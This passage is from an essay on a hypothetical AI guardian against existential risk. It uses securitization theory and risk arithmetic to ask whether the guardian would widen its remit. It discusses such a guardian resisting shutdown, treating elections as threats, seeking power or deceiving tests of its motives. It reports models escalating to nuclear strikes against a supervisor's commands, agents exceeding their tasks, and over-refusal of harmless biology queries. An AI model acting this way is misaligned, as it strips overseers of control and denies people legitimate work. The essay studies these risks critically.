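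The power to shut down an AI guardian would be one safeguard, and the AI Kill Switch Act's definition seems to cover such a system. If the guardian took a risky action that its developer had not intended, American officials could order the developer to switch it off. But the guardian might count its own shutdown among the dangers to humanity and resist it.

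## Would an AI guardian treat more and more domains as existential threats?

A guardian that counted its own shutdown among the dangers to humanity would have extended its task from plagues and weapons to politics, because shutdown orders come from governments. Wæver had a similar worry about the wideners' concept of security. Applied to an AI guardian, the worry rests on five premises:

1. The guardian must prevent existential harm.
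2. Some causal chain links almost any domain to such harm.
3. The guardian judges which links matter.
4. It counts a missed threat as far worse than a false alarm.
5. Nobody can refuse its measures.

If all five premises are true, the guardian will end up intervening in most areas of life. The first four concern the guardian's own judgement, and the last concerns everyone else's power. A guardian that governments could overrule might still propose measures everywhere.

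The argument could imply that a guardian would treat a great many domains as dangerous from its first day, or that it would start with a few and keep adding more. Most of the arithmetic supports the first conclusion. The second needs something that changes over time, such as better sensors or a rule that keeps old alarms in force.

### How much prevention is enough

A mandate that said only "prevent existential catastrophe" would set no limit on an AI guardian's duty, because some chance of catastrophe always remains and the guardian could always reduce it a little further. A lifeguard has to prevent drownings, but custom limits his duty. Nobody expects him to close the beach on a calm day, and swimmers would complain if he did.

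Designers could narrow the mandate by telling the guardian to keep the chance of catastrophe below 1 in 100,000 a year and to leave people alone once it had done so. The first premise would still hold, but it would justify much less. However, nobody can directly observe a probability that small. A guardian unsure whether it had met the target would have a reason to keep a safety margin and collect more information, which usually means more surveillance.

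### Chains that lead to catastrophe

In one hypothetical scenario, a fertilizer shortage causes harvests to fail in a nuclear-armed country, food riots bring down its government, a faction seizes some of the warheads, and the war that follows draws in the great powers. It is easy to construct similar scenarios that begin with interest rates or school curricula.

People who argue about AI already reason in chains of roughly this length. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the reasoning behind 1,943 conclusions from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. The arguments typically had four to seven premises, and speakers left about a third of their causal claims unstated. Guests who disagreed about existential risk differed mainly over causes and forecasts. The optimist Yann LeCun and the pessimist Roman Yampolskiy both regarded human extinction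 as unacceptable and agreed about the current state of the technology.

If people who share facts and values still disagree about which chains of events are plausible, a guardian could not resolve the disagreement by consulting an expert consensus. The evidence for this kind of disagreement is limited, because a premise in an argument differs from a step in a chain of events, and podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts.

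The second premise is therefore true but weak. A chain can exist and still be very improbable, so its existence matters only if the guardian acts on improbable chains.

### When a long chain justifies intervention

A guardian that weighed costs against benefits would intervene when

p × r × L > c

Here p is the chance that a domain leads to catastrophe, r is the share of that risk that the intervention removes, L is the loss in a catastrophe and c is the harm the intervention does. Suppose a catastrophe would kill 8 billion people and a measure would remove half the risk. Suppose also that the measure would do harm equal to 4,000 deaths, perhaps by delaying some medicines. The guardian should act whenever p is greater than 4,000 / (0.5 × 8 billion), which is one in a million.

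If each of the four steps in the fertilizer story has a 10 per cent chance of following from the one before, the whole chain has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, which is a hundred times the threshold. On average, the measure would save 400,000 lives and cause 4,000 deaths. Even a chain of five such steps would qualify. The guardian can reach this result without bad motives or arithmetic errors.

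What the calculation leaves out is the danger of the intervention itself. Let q be the chance that it causes a loss as large as L, such as the permanent loss of self-government. Then the condition becomes

p × r × L > c + q × L

If q is 1 in 10,000, the loss rises from 4,000 lives to 804,000. The threshold for p rises to about 1 in 5,000, so the four-step chain no longer qualifies.

The next table shows how the threshold depends on what the guardian counts. Two rows include future generations, which makes the loss much larger. Nick Bostrom has argued that at least 10,000 trillion people could live on Earth in the future.

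| What the guardian assumes | Threshold for p | Does a 1 in 10,000 chain qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion lives at stake, half the risk removed | 1 in 1 million | Yes |
| The same, but only 0.5 per cent of the risk removed | 1 in 10,000 | It only breaks even |
| 10,000 trillion lives at stake, half the risk removed | 1 in 1.25 trillion | Yes |
| 8 billion lives, plus a 1 in 10,000 chance of an equal loss from intervening | About 1 in 5,000 | No |
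| 10,000 trillion lives, plus the same chance of an equal loss | 1 in 5,000 | No |

A guardian that counted future generations but ignored the dangers it poses itself would act on a threat that required twelve steps in a row, each with a 10 per cent chance of happening. Once it counts those dangers, its threshold for acting stays close to q / r however large the loss L is, because L appears on both sides of the comparison and nearly cancels out.

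Removing half the risk is also an optimistic assumption for a long chain, because closing one route often leaves others open. For example, someone who cannot buy a DNA machine may be able to borrow one.

The weak point of this more cautious calculation is that q is a guess. For the four-step chain, intervention breaks even when q is about 1 in 20,000, so a guardian that put q at 1 in 40,000 would intervene after all. No existing method can distinguish a chance of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in 40,000 for an event that has never happened. Some people would also deny that losing self-government is as bad as everyone dying.

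Small dangers also add up. If a guardian carried out 1,000 interventions, each with an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of ending self-government, there would be a nearly 10 per cent chance that at least one did so. Real interventions would not be independent. A camera network might be fairly harmless until the same system also controlled bank payments, so the guardian would have to assess its powers together.

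### Errors in the guardian's estimates

A guardian's errors in estimating risk would directly affect its decisions, and these errors multiply when a threat depends on a long chain of steps. If the guardian estimated each of four steps at twice its true probability, it would overstate the danger sixteenfold.

A guardian that examined millions of chains and acted on the most alarming would tend to pick those whose danger it had overestimated, so its errors would not simply average out. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this problem the optimizer's curse in 2006. The standard remedy is to discount estimates that rest on little evidence, and a competent guardian could apply it.

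Security agencies run by humans have often treated a lack of evidence as a reason to act. In *The technopolitics of cybersecurity*, Aanonsen (2025) describes how precaution shifts the burden of proof from people who want to act, who would otherwise have to show that something is dangerous, to people who want to wait. The unknown itself then becomes a sign of risk.

One of Aanonsen's cases is EINSTEIN, a system dating from 2003 that detects intrusions into US government networks. Intrusion detection traditionally looks for signatures, the known patterns of earlier attacks. EINSTEIN later began to detect anomalies too, departures from the usual pattern of data, and such systems keep updating what counts as usual. An anomaly is neither normal nor a known attack, so analysts had another category to deal with. In Aanonsen's account, the tools that assess risks help to produce them.

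A guardian's concerns could plausibly grow this way. Each new source of data would contain irregularities that the guardian could not have noticed before, and some would look like the start of a chain. But an alert on a government network usually leads to an investigation rather than an emergency measure. Watching more domains would lead the guardian to control more of them only if it acted on alerts it had not explained.

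### Missed threats and false alarms

Even a very accurate guardian would raise more false alarms than true ones, because real existential threats are rare. Suppose it examines 1,000 domains, one of which is an existential threat, and that it detects real threats 99 per cent of the time and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless domains. It would almost certainly flag the dangerous domain, along with about ten harmless ones.

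A flagged domain would then have only a 9 per cent chance of being dangerous. Even a guardian that calculated this correctly would act, because 9 per cent is far above any threshold in the table.

The guardian could check again before acting. If it required two independent flags, the expected number of false alarms would fall from ten to 0.1, while the chance of missing the real threat would rise from 1 per cent to 2. That would be an excellent trade for most purposes, but a guardian that weighed an extra 1 per cent chance of missing a threat to 8 billion people against ten needless interventions might well reject it. The argument therefore depends heavily on the fourth premise.

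Whether false alarms accumulate depends mostly on whether the guardian withdraws old ones. Suppose it re-examined every domain once a year, and its errors each year were independent of those in other years. If it never withdrew a flag, it would have flagged about 395 of the 999 harmless domains after fifty years. If it withdrew any flag that the next check didn't confirm, the number would stay at around ten.

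AI companies already face a small version of this choice when they decide which requests their models should refuse. When Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model in 2026, it blocked almost all biology queries. The company explained in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that it had expected many false alarms, which would send legitimate users to a less capable model, but that misuse in biology could be catastrophic. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thought this priority understandable, although the vast majority of requests are not malicious. People, not an AI, decided to restrict a whole field of science, but their reasoning was the kind the fourth premise predicts.

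Other developers make this trade-off very differently. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models 141 requests about protein design, arranged in groups of three. The task was the same within each group, but the target varied from a harmless human protein to one from a dangerous pathogen or toxin. Refusal rates ranged from under 1 per cent to about 95 per cent. Models that refused more often were not necessarily better at telling harmless requests from risky ones. Grok 4.20 was the best at this but ranked only seventh by overall refusals.

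According to a leaderboard from Applied Scientific Intelligence, the company that ran the test, Grok 4.20 refused 3 per cent of the harmless requests and 82 per cent of the riskiest group. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused every request in the riskiest group, but also 32 per cent of the harmless ones. Even the riskiest group described legitimate research, so refusing those requests was not always correct. Nearly all the refusals from Anthropic's models carried the same reason code, which suggests a standard filter more than a judgement about each request.

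Refusals by Anthropic's models have not risen steadily. The post *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card, Alignment and Safety* reports that Opus 4.5, released in 2025, refused 0.23 per cent of harmless requests in Anthropic's general test, compared with 0.05 per cent for Sonnet 4.5. The refusals were concentrated in subjects such as chemical weapons and cybersecurity. In June 2026, Anthropic said that Sonnet 5 refused malicious cyber requests in its coding tool much more reliably than its predecessor, but also refused more harmless ones. A month later, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 had one of the lowest rates of needless refusal among recent models. By September, Anthropic had chosen a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because its cyber abilities had grown, yet the model's safeguards produced fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch.

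These cases make the fourth premise believable as a starting point, because designers who fear catastrophe accept many false alarms. They also show that designers can narrow a filter later. But Anthropic had customers who complained and competitors who would take their business, and a guardian would have neither. Closing a laboratory also harms people much more than refusing to answer a question.

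### Do threats look more common as they become rare?

A successful guardian would see fewer and fewer real threats. It might then relax or start to count milder things as threats. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) found in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* that people tend to do the latter.

In the first of their seven studies, 21 Harvard students looked at 1,000 dots, one at a time, and decided whether each was blue. The colours ranged from very purple to very blue, and at first half the dots came from the blue end of the range. That share stayed the same for some students, but for the others it fell to 6 per cent after the first 200 dots. As blue dots became rare, these students began to call dots blue that they had earlier said were not.

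The effect persisted even when the researchers told students that blue dots would become rarer, when the change was sudden, and when they asked students to be consistent and offered the five most consistent $10 each. It also worked in reverse, so students called fewer dots blue when blue dots became more common.

Two of the other studies used tasks closer to a guardian's work. In one, 48 students judged whether computer-generated faces belonged to people who were a threat. When threatening faces became rare, the students began to see neutral faces as threatening. In the other, participants reviewed 240 research proposals as members of a mock ethics board. As unethical proposals became rare, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones. Levari and colleagues suggest that this effect may keep well-meaning institutions from noticing their own success.

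The studies apply only partly to an AI guardian. The students worked without a fixed definition, and the researchers note that a question like "Is this face threatening?" has no objectively correct answer. A guardian might have a definition, such as Bostrom's 15 per cent of the world's population, but whether something "could lead to" that harm is as vague as whether a face is "threatening". The students also faced no penalty for a false alarm. Other research, mostly on people searching images for a target, has found the opposite effect. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) describe a large body of work in which people miss a higher proportion of targets when targets are rare.

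Feedback may explain some of the difference, since a searcher who learns about each mistake can adjust. A guardian would often get no such feedback. If it closed a laboratory and no plague followed, that alone would not show whether the closure was necessary.

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of the effect in large language models. The closest experiment is in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, a 2025 conference paper in which Albrecht and Spektor trained a tiny neural network with a short memory to sort numbers into two categories. When one category became rare, the network favoured the common one instead. It misclassified 39 per cent of the rare items as common and almost never made the opposite error.

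This network is far too small to support many conclusions about a guardian, but the reason for its behaviour is relevant. Albrecht and Spektor point out that systems trained for overall accuracy tend to favour the more common category, unless designers give extra weight to errors about the rare one. A guardian's designers would almost certainly add that weight, because they would want it to miss as few catastrophes as possible. This weighting might lead a guardian to widen its category of threats, even if it had no human-like tendency to do so.

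Albrecht and Spektor also mention a later finding by Levari that the effect shrank or disappeared when people saw more extreme examples of a category as it became less common. Overseers could therefore occasionally show a guardian realistic simulations of severe threats, so that it did not judge each case only against a period with few threats. Whether this would work on an AI is unknown.

### AI models in simulated crises

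Language models escalate in simulated crises. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model chose from 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini 3 Flash in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

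GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. In a scenario about the survival of its regime, it wrote that "existential framing and time pressure risk biasing assessments toward worst-case interpretations". This described the danger in securitization quite well, but describing the danger did not reliably lead to restraint. Later in the same game, GPT-5.2 chose a large nuclear strike, which an accident built into the simulation then escalated to all-out war.

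Payne's models played a game that had to have a winner, against an opponent that was also trying to win. Deadlines appeared only in particular scenarios, so their effect is hard to separate from that of the scenarios' other details. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) notes that the games were also all in English.

Models can escalate without a rival model to provoke them. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarizes a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues of 12 models in simulated settings. Some took catastrophic actions without being told to, and even launched nuclear strikes in defiance of a supervisor's commands. Stronger reasoning did not prevent this behavior.

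*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, tested the language of existential threat more directly. The researchers gave eight models 151 scenarios written by international relations experts. They varied the country and the wording and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. Some crisis scenarios had a second version with two extra sentences, one saying that the situation endangered the state's survival and the other raising a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response.

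The extra sentences made three models more likely to threaten or use nuclear weapons, by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT and 4.1 for GLM. The other five models showed no significant change. Because the two sentences always appeared together, the study cannot show whether the threat to survival or the mention of a strike caused the increase. The country being advised made a bigger difference. On average, models chose a nuclear option in 31 per cent of answers when they advised North Korea and in 10 per cent when they advised the United States.

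The benchmark's questions about stopping another state's nuclear programme resemble a guardian's work more closely. Each included a sentence about an existential threat, yet no model chose the strongest intervention in more than 9 per cent of its answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in under 1 per cent and recommended no intervention in 48 per cent. There was no version of these questions without the sentence, so it may still have had some effect, but it clearly did not push the models to extremes.

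The same study also found inconsistent answers, which are a separate reason for concern. In the crisis scenarios, a model gave the same answer all five times to only 43 per cent of the questions. For 24 per cent, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A guardian this inconsistent would sometimes flag a domain in one assessment and clear it in the next. If flags were hard to withdraw, that inconsistency alone would increase the number of domains treated as existential threats.

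The argument is about how a guardian would decide what counts as a threat. None of these studies measures that, because the researchers gave the models a threat and asked how strongly to respond. A better test would give a model a long stream of reports from many domains, make real dangers rarer over time, and record which reports it flagged as threats.

Even good results on such a test would be hard to interpret if the model suspected it was being tested, because a guardian might be more restrained in an evaluation than in real use. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening.

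### Growth from the mandate and growth from self-interest

Security agencies sometimes expand because they benefit from it. Bigo describes agencies competing for money and standing, and Aanonsen cites scholars who think authorities use vague but urgent risks to extend their control. Aanonsen also observes that risk practices can expand beyond what anyone intended. An AI guardian could expand in either way, and each would need a different remedy.

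A guardian's mandate could lead it to extend its control even if it had no desire for power. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, because both help it achieve the goal. For a guardian, these reasons would be unusually strong. If it believed that it halved a yearly 1 in 1,000 chance of human extinction, it would value its work at 4 million lives a year. It would then see a year-long shutdown for inspection as a disaster, and would see an election the same way if it might bring supporters of the inspection to power.

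A guardian would expand out of self-interest if it valued its own power or survival for its own sake. Training might produce this motive by accident, for instance if designers rewarded the system for every year it stayed in operation. Such a guardian would present its expansion as necessary for humanity, and so would a guardian that sincerely believed it was.

One way to tell whether a guardian cares only about its mandate or wants power would be to offer it a measure that reduced both the danger and its own importance. For example, governments might propose building vaccine factories that could respond to any new disease within weeks, which would make screening DNA orders less necessary. A guardian that cared only about its mandate should welcome the factories, while one that wanted power would have a reason to find fault with the plan. The test is far from conclusive, because a clever system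 could give up a little power to protect the rest.

Recent incidents suggest that a task alone can lead an AI system to overstep its limits. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) recalls that AI agents in one of the institute's cyber tests took sustained action against real people, beyond what their task covered, and counts this among several such incidents across the industry. An agent pursuing its assignment too hard is enough to explain these incidents, so they do not establish a desire for power.

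Designers can do more about expansion that comes from the guardian's mandate than about expansion that comes from a desire for power. They can tell the guardian to weigh the harm its intrusions do, set a level of risk at which it must stop, and make flags expire. A guardian that wanted power for itself might follow such rules only while they suited it, and no wording of the mandate would fix that.

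### The case for a well-calibrated guardian

Defenders of the idea can reply that an AI guardian would lack the incentives that lead officials to exaggerate threats. It would have no budget to protect and no election to win. Kennedy could use the missile gap in a campaign, but a guardian would gain nothing from frightening people unless its designers had made a mistake. Nobody would dismiss it for failing to prevent a single attack, so it would not need to exaggerate every danger.

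An AI guardian could also be well calibrated, meaning that events it gave a 10 per cent chance would happen about 10 per cent of the time. Overseers could check this by having it forecast thousands of ordinary events, such as local outbreaks and industrial accidents, a test few ministers have ever taken.

A guardian could also explicitly count the harm from its own intrusion. When a government expands surveillance, it rarely publishes an estimate of the chance that a later government will use it to end democracy. A guardian could include that chance in every decision and show its overseers the figure. In the earlier calculation, including it raised the threshold two hundredfold. The guardian might then close fewer laboratories and read fewer letters than a frightened legislature would.

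Much of this is persuasive. A guardian would not have to treat everything as an existential threat, because the first and fourth premises depend on choices that its designers could make differently. But calibration helps less than it seems to, because even a perfectly accurate estimate of 1 in 10,000 still justifies intervention if the guardian ignores the dangers it poses itself. A good record on local outbreaks is also weak evidence of how well it forecasts events with a 1 in 10,000 chance, since overseers would need tens of thousands of comparable cases to check those forecasts. A guardian that faces no elections also lacks a restraint that applies to politicians, who sometimes withdraw unpopular measures because they fear the voters.

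The most attractive part of the case is that a guardian might reduce the need for exceptional measures by handling dangers early. An outbreak that doubles every three days grows from ten cases to about 10,000 in a month. A guardian that noticed the first ten cases could ask just those ten people to stay at home. In March 2020, the French government confined about 67 million. Fewer emergencies would also mean fewer occasions for anyone to claim a special right, as Wæver wanted.

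But handling dangers early means acting while the chain is still long and its outcome is improbable. Most clusters of ten cases die out on their own, so most of the guardian's early measures would be responses to false alarms. That is acceptable if each measure is as mild as a few days at home, because c and q are then very small. The monitoring would be a larger problem. To find ten sick people in time, the guardian would have to watch everyone's health constantly, and an accurate estimate of q would have to include what else the guardian, or whoever took control of it, could do with that knowledge.

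## When is it right to treat an issue as an existential threat?

A guardian that watched everyone's health so that governments never needed another lockdown might be a good arrangement or a terrible one. In such choices, the Copenhagen School generally prefers normal politics. Wæver thought that every securitization has certain bad effects: "the logic of necessity", a narrowing of choice and more power for a small elite. Floyd quotes these in *Symposium introduction*, part of a journal symposium on her work.

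Choices narrow because anyone who asks about a measure's drawbacks seems to be weighing lives against lesser concerns. Officials gain power because they hold secret information and command the police. The school also fears escalation. When a frightened state buys missiles, its neighbour sees them and buys some too, a pattern international relations scholars call the security dilemma.

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde allowed some exceptions. They thought a state facing a "barbarian aggressor" might have no alternative to securitization, and that environmental campaigners could find it tactically useful. Floyd, in *Security and the Environment*, pointed out that the school judges securitization by its consequences, so its judgment should change with them. Suspending ordinary politics is always wrong only if democratic decision-making matters more than anything else, including the relief of great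 suffering.

Floyd also doubted that ending a securitization reliably brings back debate. The Clinton administration presented environmental damage as a threat to the American people, but its actions did not match its words, and she concluded that the administration benefited most. Under George W. Bush, the same issues stopped being security matters and almost disappeared from the government's agenda.

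### The democratic objection

Aradau (2004), in *Security and the democratic scene*, objects to security on principle. She sees a choice between a democratic politics of universal norms and slow procedures and an exceptional politics of "speed and enemy exclusion". On this view, even a securitization that saved lives would harm democracy, because it would rush the decision and cast somebody as the enemy. Her alternative is a form of emancipation based on universality and recognition, in which the people whom security policy excludes claim the same standing as everyone else.

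In an early reply, *Securitization theory and securitization studies*, Taureck (2006), who later published as Floyd, argued that Aradau had mistaken a tool for a political programme, because securitization theory studies what security does, while Aradau asks what it should do. This defends the theory as a method of analysis, but someone deciding whether to declare an emergency still needs an answer to Aradau's question.

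Roe (2012), in *Is securitization a 'negative' concept?*, answered her more directly. He separated her complaint that security speeds up decisions (process) from her complaint that it produces enemies (outcome). He thought both complaints assumed that security always follows Carl Schmitt's logic. In the later symposium, Roe added that legislatures usually keep a prominent role in emergencies, and that slow, open debate can also end in violent policies.

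Roe uses the example of a wave of burglaries to show how security measures can vary. The police can arrest the burglars, householders can fit alarms, or the city can open youth centres that teach disaffected young people a trade. Only the arrests treat anyone much like an enemy. But the youth centres would normally count as social policy, so Roe's defence of security depends partly on defining it broadly.

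Real emergencies support both Roe and Aradau. In March 2020, the French parliament obtained a safeguard clause within a week, which supports Roe's view. In October 2001, however, the United States Senate approved the Patriot Act, a long and complicated surveillance law, by 98 votes to 1, six weeks after the September 11 attacks. The speed and fear that worried Aradau left senators little room to refuse. Roe seems right that securitization need not damage democracy, but a parliamentary vote is weak evidence that it has done no damage.

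Pandemics and climate change are the usual examples of dangers that may deserve emergency treatment. Sears, who studied why great powers fail to act on real threats, wanted more securitization on humanity's behalf. Floyd argues that the deaths from Covid-19 and the success of lockdowns suggest that securitization is sometimes permissible and perhaps required. The evidence on lockdowns is more mixed. Sweden, which took milder measures, had far more deaths in 2020 than its Nordic neighbours, but one of Europe's lower rates of excess death over the whole pandemic.

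### What HIV/AIDS gained and lost

HIV is a harder test because the epidemic has lasted for decades. In January 2000 the UN Security Council debated AIDS in Africa, the first time it had treated a disease as a threat to peace and security. That July it passed a resolution largely about infection among peacekeepers.

Elbe (2006), in *Should HIV/AIDS be securitized?*, thought that security language could bring the epidemic attention and money, but identified four dangers:

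- Work on the disease could move from civil society to armies and intelligence agencies, which have the power to override the civil liberties of people with HIV.
- Help for other countries would come to depend on narrow national interest instead of altruism.
- Governments could put their elites and soldiers first in line for funds, since these groups maintain security.
- Describing the disease as an overwhelming threat would undo efforts to make living with HIV seem normal.

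Elbe concluded that securitization theory cannot settle the dilemma, although people who know the dangers can try to reduce them.

It is hard to tell how much describing AIDS as a security threat achieved. The largest new AIDS programme came in 2003, when President Bush asked Congress for $15 billion over five years. He called it a "work of mercy", Congress approved it through its normal process, and most of the people it treated were civilians. This suggests that appeals to altruism could raise money without much help from security arguments, though earlier warnings about unstable states may have made Congress more receptive.

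The danger to civil liberties had a precedent in Cuba, which confined people with HIV to sanatoriums from 1986 until the early 1990s. Cuba's infection rate was very low, but researchers disagree about how much the confinement contributed to it.

In *Infectious Diseases, Security and Ethics*, Selgelid and Enemark consider a rule that would reserve securitization for pathogens that spread rapidly. HIV would not qualify, even though it has killed more than 40 million people, several times the official death toll of Covid-19. The rule makes some sense, because a few weeks of confinement can stop a fast outbreak, while a slow epidemic would require years of it. A disease's death toll is therefore a poor guide to whether emergency measures suit it.

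### Floyd's rules for a just securitization

Floyd wanted something more systematic than case-by-case judgement, so in a 2011 article she proposed three criteria for justified securitization. The threat must objectively exist. The referent object must be morally legitimate, meaning that it serves human well-being. The response must be appropriate, which requires that it fit the aggressor's capabilities and that the actor's intentions be sincere.

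Floyd, in *The Morality of Security* (2019), expanded these into a full theory modelled on the just war tradition, which addresses when war is permissible and how to fight it. She chose this model because securitization, like war, uses extraordinary and harmful measures, sometimes for dubious ends. She quotes the criminologist Lucia Zedner, who compared security to a fire engine that may run people over on its way to the fire. In 2005, for example, London police shot dead Jean Charles de Menezes, an electrician on his way to work, after mistaking him for a terrorist.

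Her theory has eleven criteria.

| Stage | Criterion | What Floyd requires |
|---|---|---|
| Beginning | Just reason | An objective danger that is sufficiently likely to destroy the referent object or its essential character |
| Beginning | Just referent | Human beings always qualify; states, societies, species and ecosystems qualify only if they serve basic human needs |
| Beginning | Right intention | The actor sincerely means to protect the referent object it named |
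| Beginning | Overall proportionality | The expected good, counting only protection from this threat, exceeds the expected harm |
| Beginning | Chance of success | Securitization is likelier to work than less harmful alternatives |
| Conduct | Proportionate measures | The measures are appropriate and aim only at the threat that justified them |
| Conduct | Necessity | The measures work, do the least overall harm possible, and harm the referent object less than stopping would |
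| Conduct | Discrimination | Those who carry out the measures respect certain human rights |
| Ending | Timing | A just securitization ends when the threat does, and an unjust one ends immediately |
| Ending | Action | The actor ideally announces the end publicly, and drops the security language and measures at once |
| Ending | Long-term aim | The actor repairs damage so that the emergency does not return |

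The rights that still apply during a securitization include the right to life and freedom from torture and arbitrary detention, according to a chapter summary of Floyd's *The Morality of Security*. The standard for a justified securitization is high, and Floyd concedes that perhaps no real case has met it.

Floyd leaves out two familiar requirements of a just war. She omits legitimate authority because, like the Copenhagen School, she accepts that groups other than states can securitize. She also omits last resort, which she uses instead to decide when securitizing becomes a duty. Nor does she require an audience's consent, which surprised the criminologist Ian Loader. Her *Securitisation and the function of functional actors* gives the example of the Ebola epidemic of 2014 and 2015, when many people in the affected parts of West Africa strongly opposed the emergency measures meant to protect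 them. She argues that a state's duty of care may require it to override such objections.

Loader also doubted that officials in a crisis would stop to work through a list, or even admit they were securitizing anything. Floyd replied that there is often more time than people assume. In Britain, two weeks passed between Boris Johnson first telling people with symptoms to stay at home and the lockdown becoming legally binding. She added that governments often break the rules of just war, but citizens can use those rules to criticize them, and she hopes citizens will use the list in the same way.

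### From permission to duty

When a case meets Floyd's first five criteria, an actor is permitted to securitize but not obliged to. In *States, last resort and the obligation to securitize*, Floyd (2019) asked when securitizing becomes a duty and compared three readings of "last resort".

On the strictest reading, a state has a duty to securitize only after it has exhausted every alternative. States would then hardly ever have this duty, because diplomats can always hold another meeting. Floyd thinks that is wrong for a danger to all of humanity, such as a highly contagious plague. On the loosest reading, a state must securitize whenever that is the best option. But a state might then have to impose emergency rule because emergency rule had a 51 per cent chance of success and ordinary politics had 49.

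Floyd prefers a middle reading, on which the duty to securitize begins once a state has tried the plausible alternatives at least once and they have failed. Floyd calls this point "must cause" in *When Is Securitization Morally Required?* (2024). States then have the first duty to protect people in their territory. In *Systemic Actors and the Obligation to Securitize* (2024), Floyd argues that if states and regional bodies fail, the duty passes to the UN Security Council.

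Floyd admits that people can die while a state tries gentler measures, and she wants scholars to agree in advance which alternatives count and how long to try them. That could work for terrorism or organized crime, which governments have faced many times. It works much less well for a catastrophe that can happen only once, because if the first alternative fails, there might be no chance to try another.

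### Knowing that a threat is real

Floyd argues that only a real threat gives just cause for breaking rules, and that without a just cause, none of her theory's other criteria can be met. The Copenhagen School, by contrast, sets aside the question of whether the threat is real.

The obvious difficulty is verifying that a threat is real. Rataj (2022), in *Beyond Floyd's Just Securitization Theory*, accepts for the sake of argument that objective threats exist, but argues that Floyd underestimates how uncertain people are about an opponent's capabilities and intentions. Baciu (2024), reviewing Floyd's later book *The Duty to Secure*, asks from whose perspective a securitization is just, since members of the Security Council often disagree about this.

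Floyd answers partly that moral philosophers usually judge defensive harm by the available evidence. By that standard, a woman who shoots a man pointing a realistic toy gun at her has acted permissibly, although she was never in danger. Floyd uses this standard for the chance of success, but it fits awkwardly with her demand for a threat that objectively exists. If a government imposed a lockdown on excellent evidence and the virus then proved harmless, the lockdown would be reasonable given the evidence but unjust because there was no objective threat.

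The evidence standard seems better for people who have to decide, because evidence is all they have to go on. The objective standard is still useful afterwards, since a government that discovers its mistake should end the emergency immediately. But the evidence standard raises the question of whose evidence counts, which matters a great deal if one party has far more than everyone else.

### The dispute over normal politics and racism

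Both Floyd and the Copenhagen School treat ordinary politics as the less harmful option. In 2019 Alison Howell and Melanie Richter-Montpetit argued in the journal *Security Dialogue* that this preference has racist foundations. In their reading, the Copenhagen School pictures normal politics as civilized discussion, with Europe as the model, and securitization as a slide back towards a "primal anarchy" that it finds especially in Africa. They said this picture hides the violence that liberal states have inflicted on colonized and Black people through normal politics. According to Floyd, they concluded that the theory could not be saved.

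Wæver and Buzan replied in the same journal that the charge was unfounded. They accused Howell and Richter-Montpetit of a "deepfake methodology" that rearranged pieces of the school's texts until they seemed to express views their authors did not hold. Howell and Richter-Montpetit had also attacked Lene Hansen's feminist critique of the theory, and she disputed their reading of her work.

The point about normal politics does not depend on whether the quotations were fair. The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 forced citizens of free states to help recapture people who had escaped slavery. The United States Congress passed it after months of debate and bargaining in which enslaved people had no vote.

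The philosopher Jessica Wolfendale uses Floyd's criteria to make a similar argument about the present: white supremacy in American policing and health care is an objective existential threat to African Americans, and ordinary politics has failed to remove it. Floyd thinks this use of her theory defends it against the charge of racism. Wolfendale's argument shows that people can use Floyd's criteria against racism, but it does not answer Howell and Richter-Montpetit's criticism of the theory Floyd started from. The preference for normal politics is most convincing where the people affected have a real share in it.

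### A guardian that bans a field of biology

Suppose an AI guardian bans all research on a group of viruses that doctors use to carry genes into patients' cells. It closes 300 laboratories and halts trials of treatments for inherited diseases. The guardian says that a small change to one of these viruses would start a pandemic that could kill 50 million people, and that any trained technician could make the change. No human scientist has noticed the danger, and the guardian refuses to explain how the change is made because the explanation would show others how to do it.

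**Just reason.** Outsiders would have to trust the guardian that the threat is real. They could examine its record on earlier warnings, but a good record would not prove that this warning is correct. A few experts could look at the evidence in confidence, as an American advisory board did in 2011 and 2012 with two papers on making bird flu spread between mammals. That would help only if the experts could follow the guardian's reasoning. Building the virus to see whether it spreads would create the danger the ban is meant to prevent.

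One useful limit in Floyd's wording is that the danger must be "sufficiently" likely, so a guardian could not justify the ban by citing a 1 in 10,000 chance of an enormous loss. But she gives no figure, and the guardian would be the one estimating the probability.

Anyone can check whether the guardian is protecting a **just referent**, because it says it is protecting human beings. If it were really protecting its own position, it would have to show that its rule served basic human needs.

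**Right intention.** Nobody can observe the guardian's intentions directly, but Floyd's earlier work suggests looking at who benefits. Outsiders could check whether the guardian exempted favoured laboratories or used the ban to acquire unrelated powers, although a patient and deceptive guardian would do neither.

**Overall proportionality.** Doctors could estimate the harm without the guardian's help. If delayed treatments would kill 20,000 people, the ban would break even when it prevented a 1 in 2,500 chance of the pandemic. Outsiders can calculate that threshold, but they cannot tell whether the true chance is above or below it.

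**Chance of success.** Biologists could propose milder measures, such as licensing the work or switching to safer viruses, and economists could estimate how much research would move underground. They might also point out that malicious people can learn from a ban where to look. But anyone judging whether a safer virus removed the danger would need to know what the danger was.

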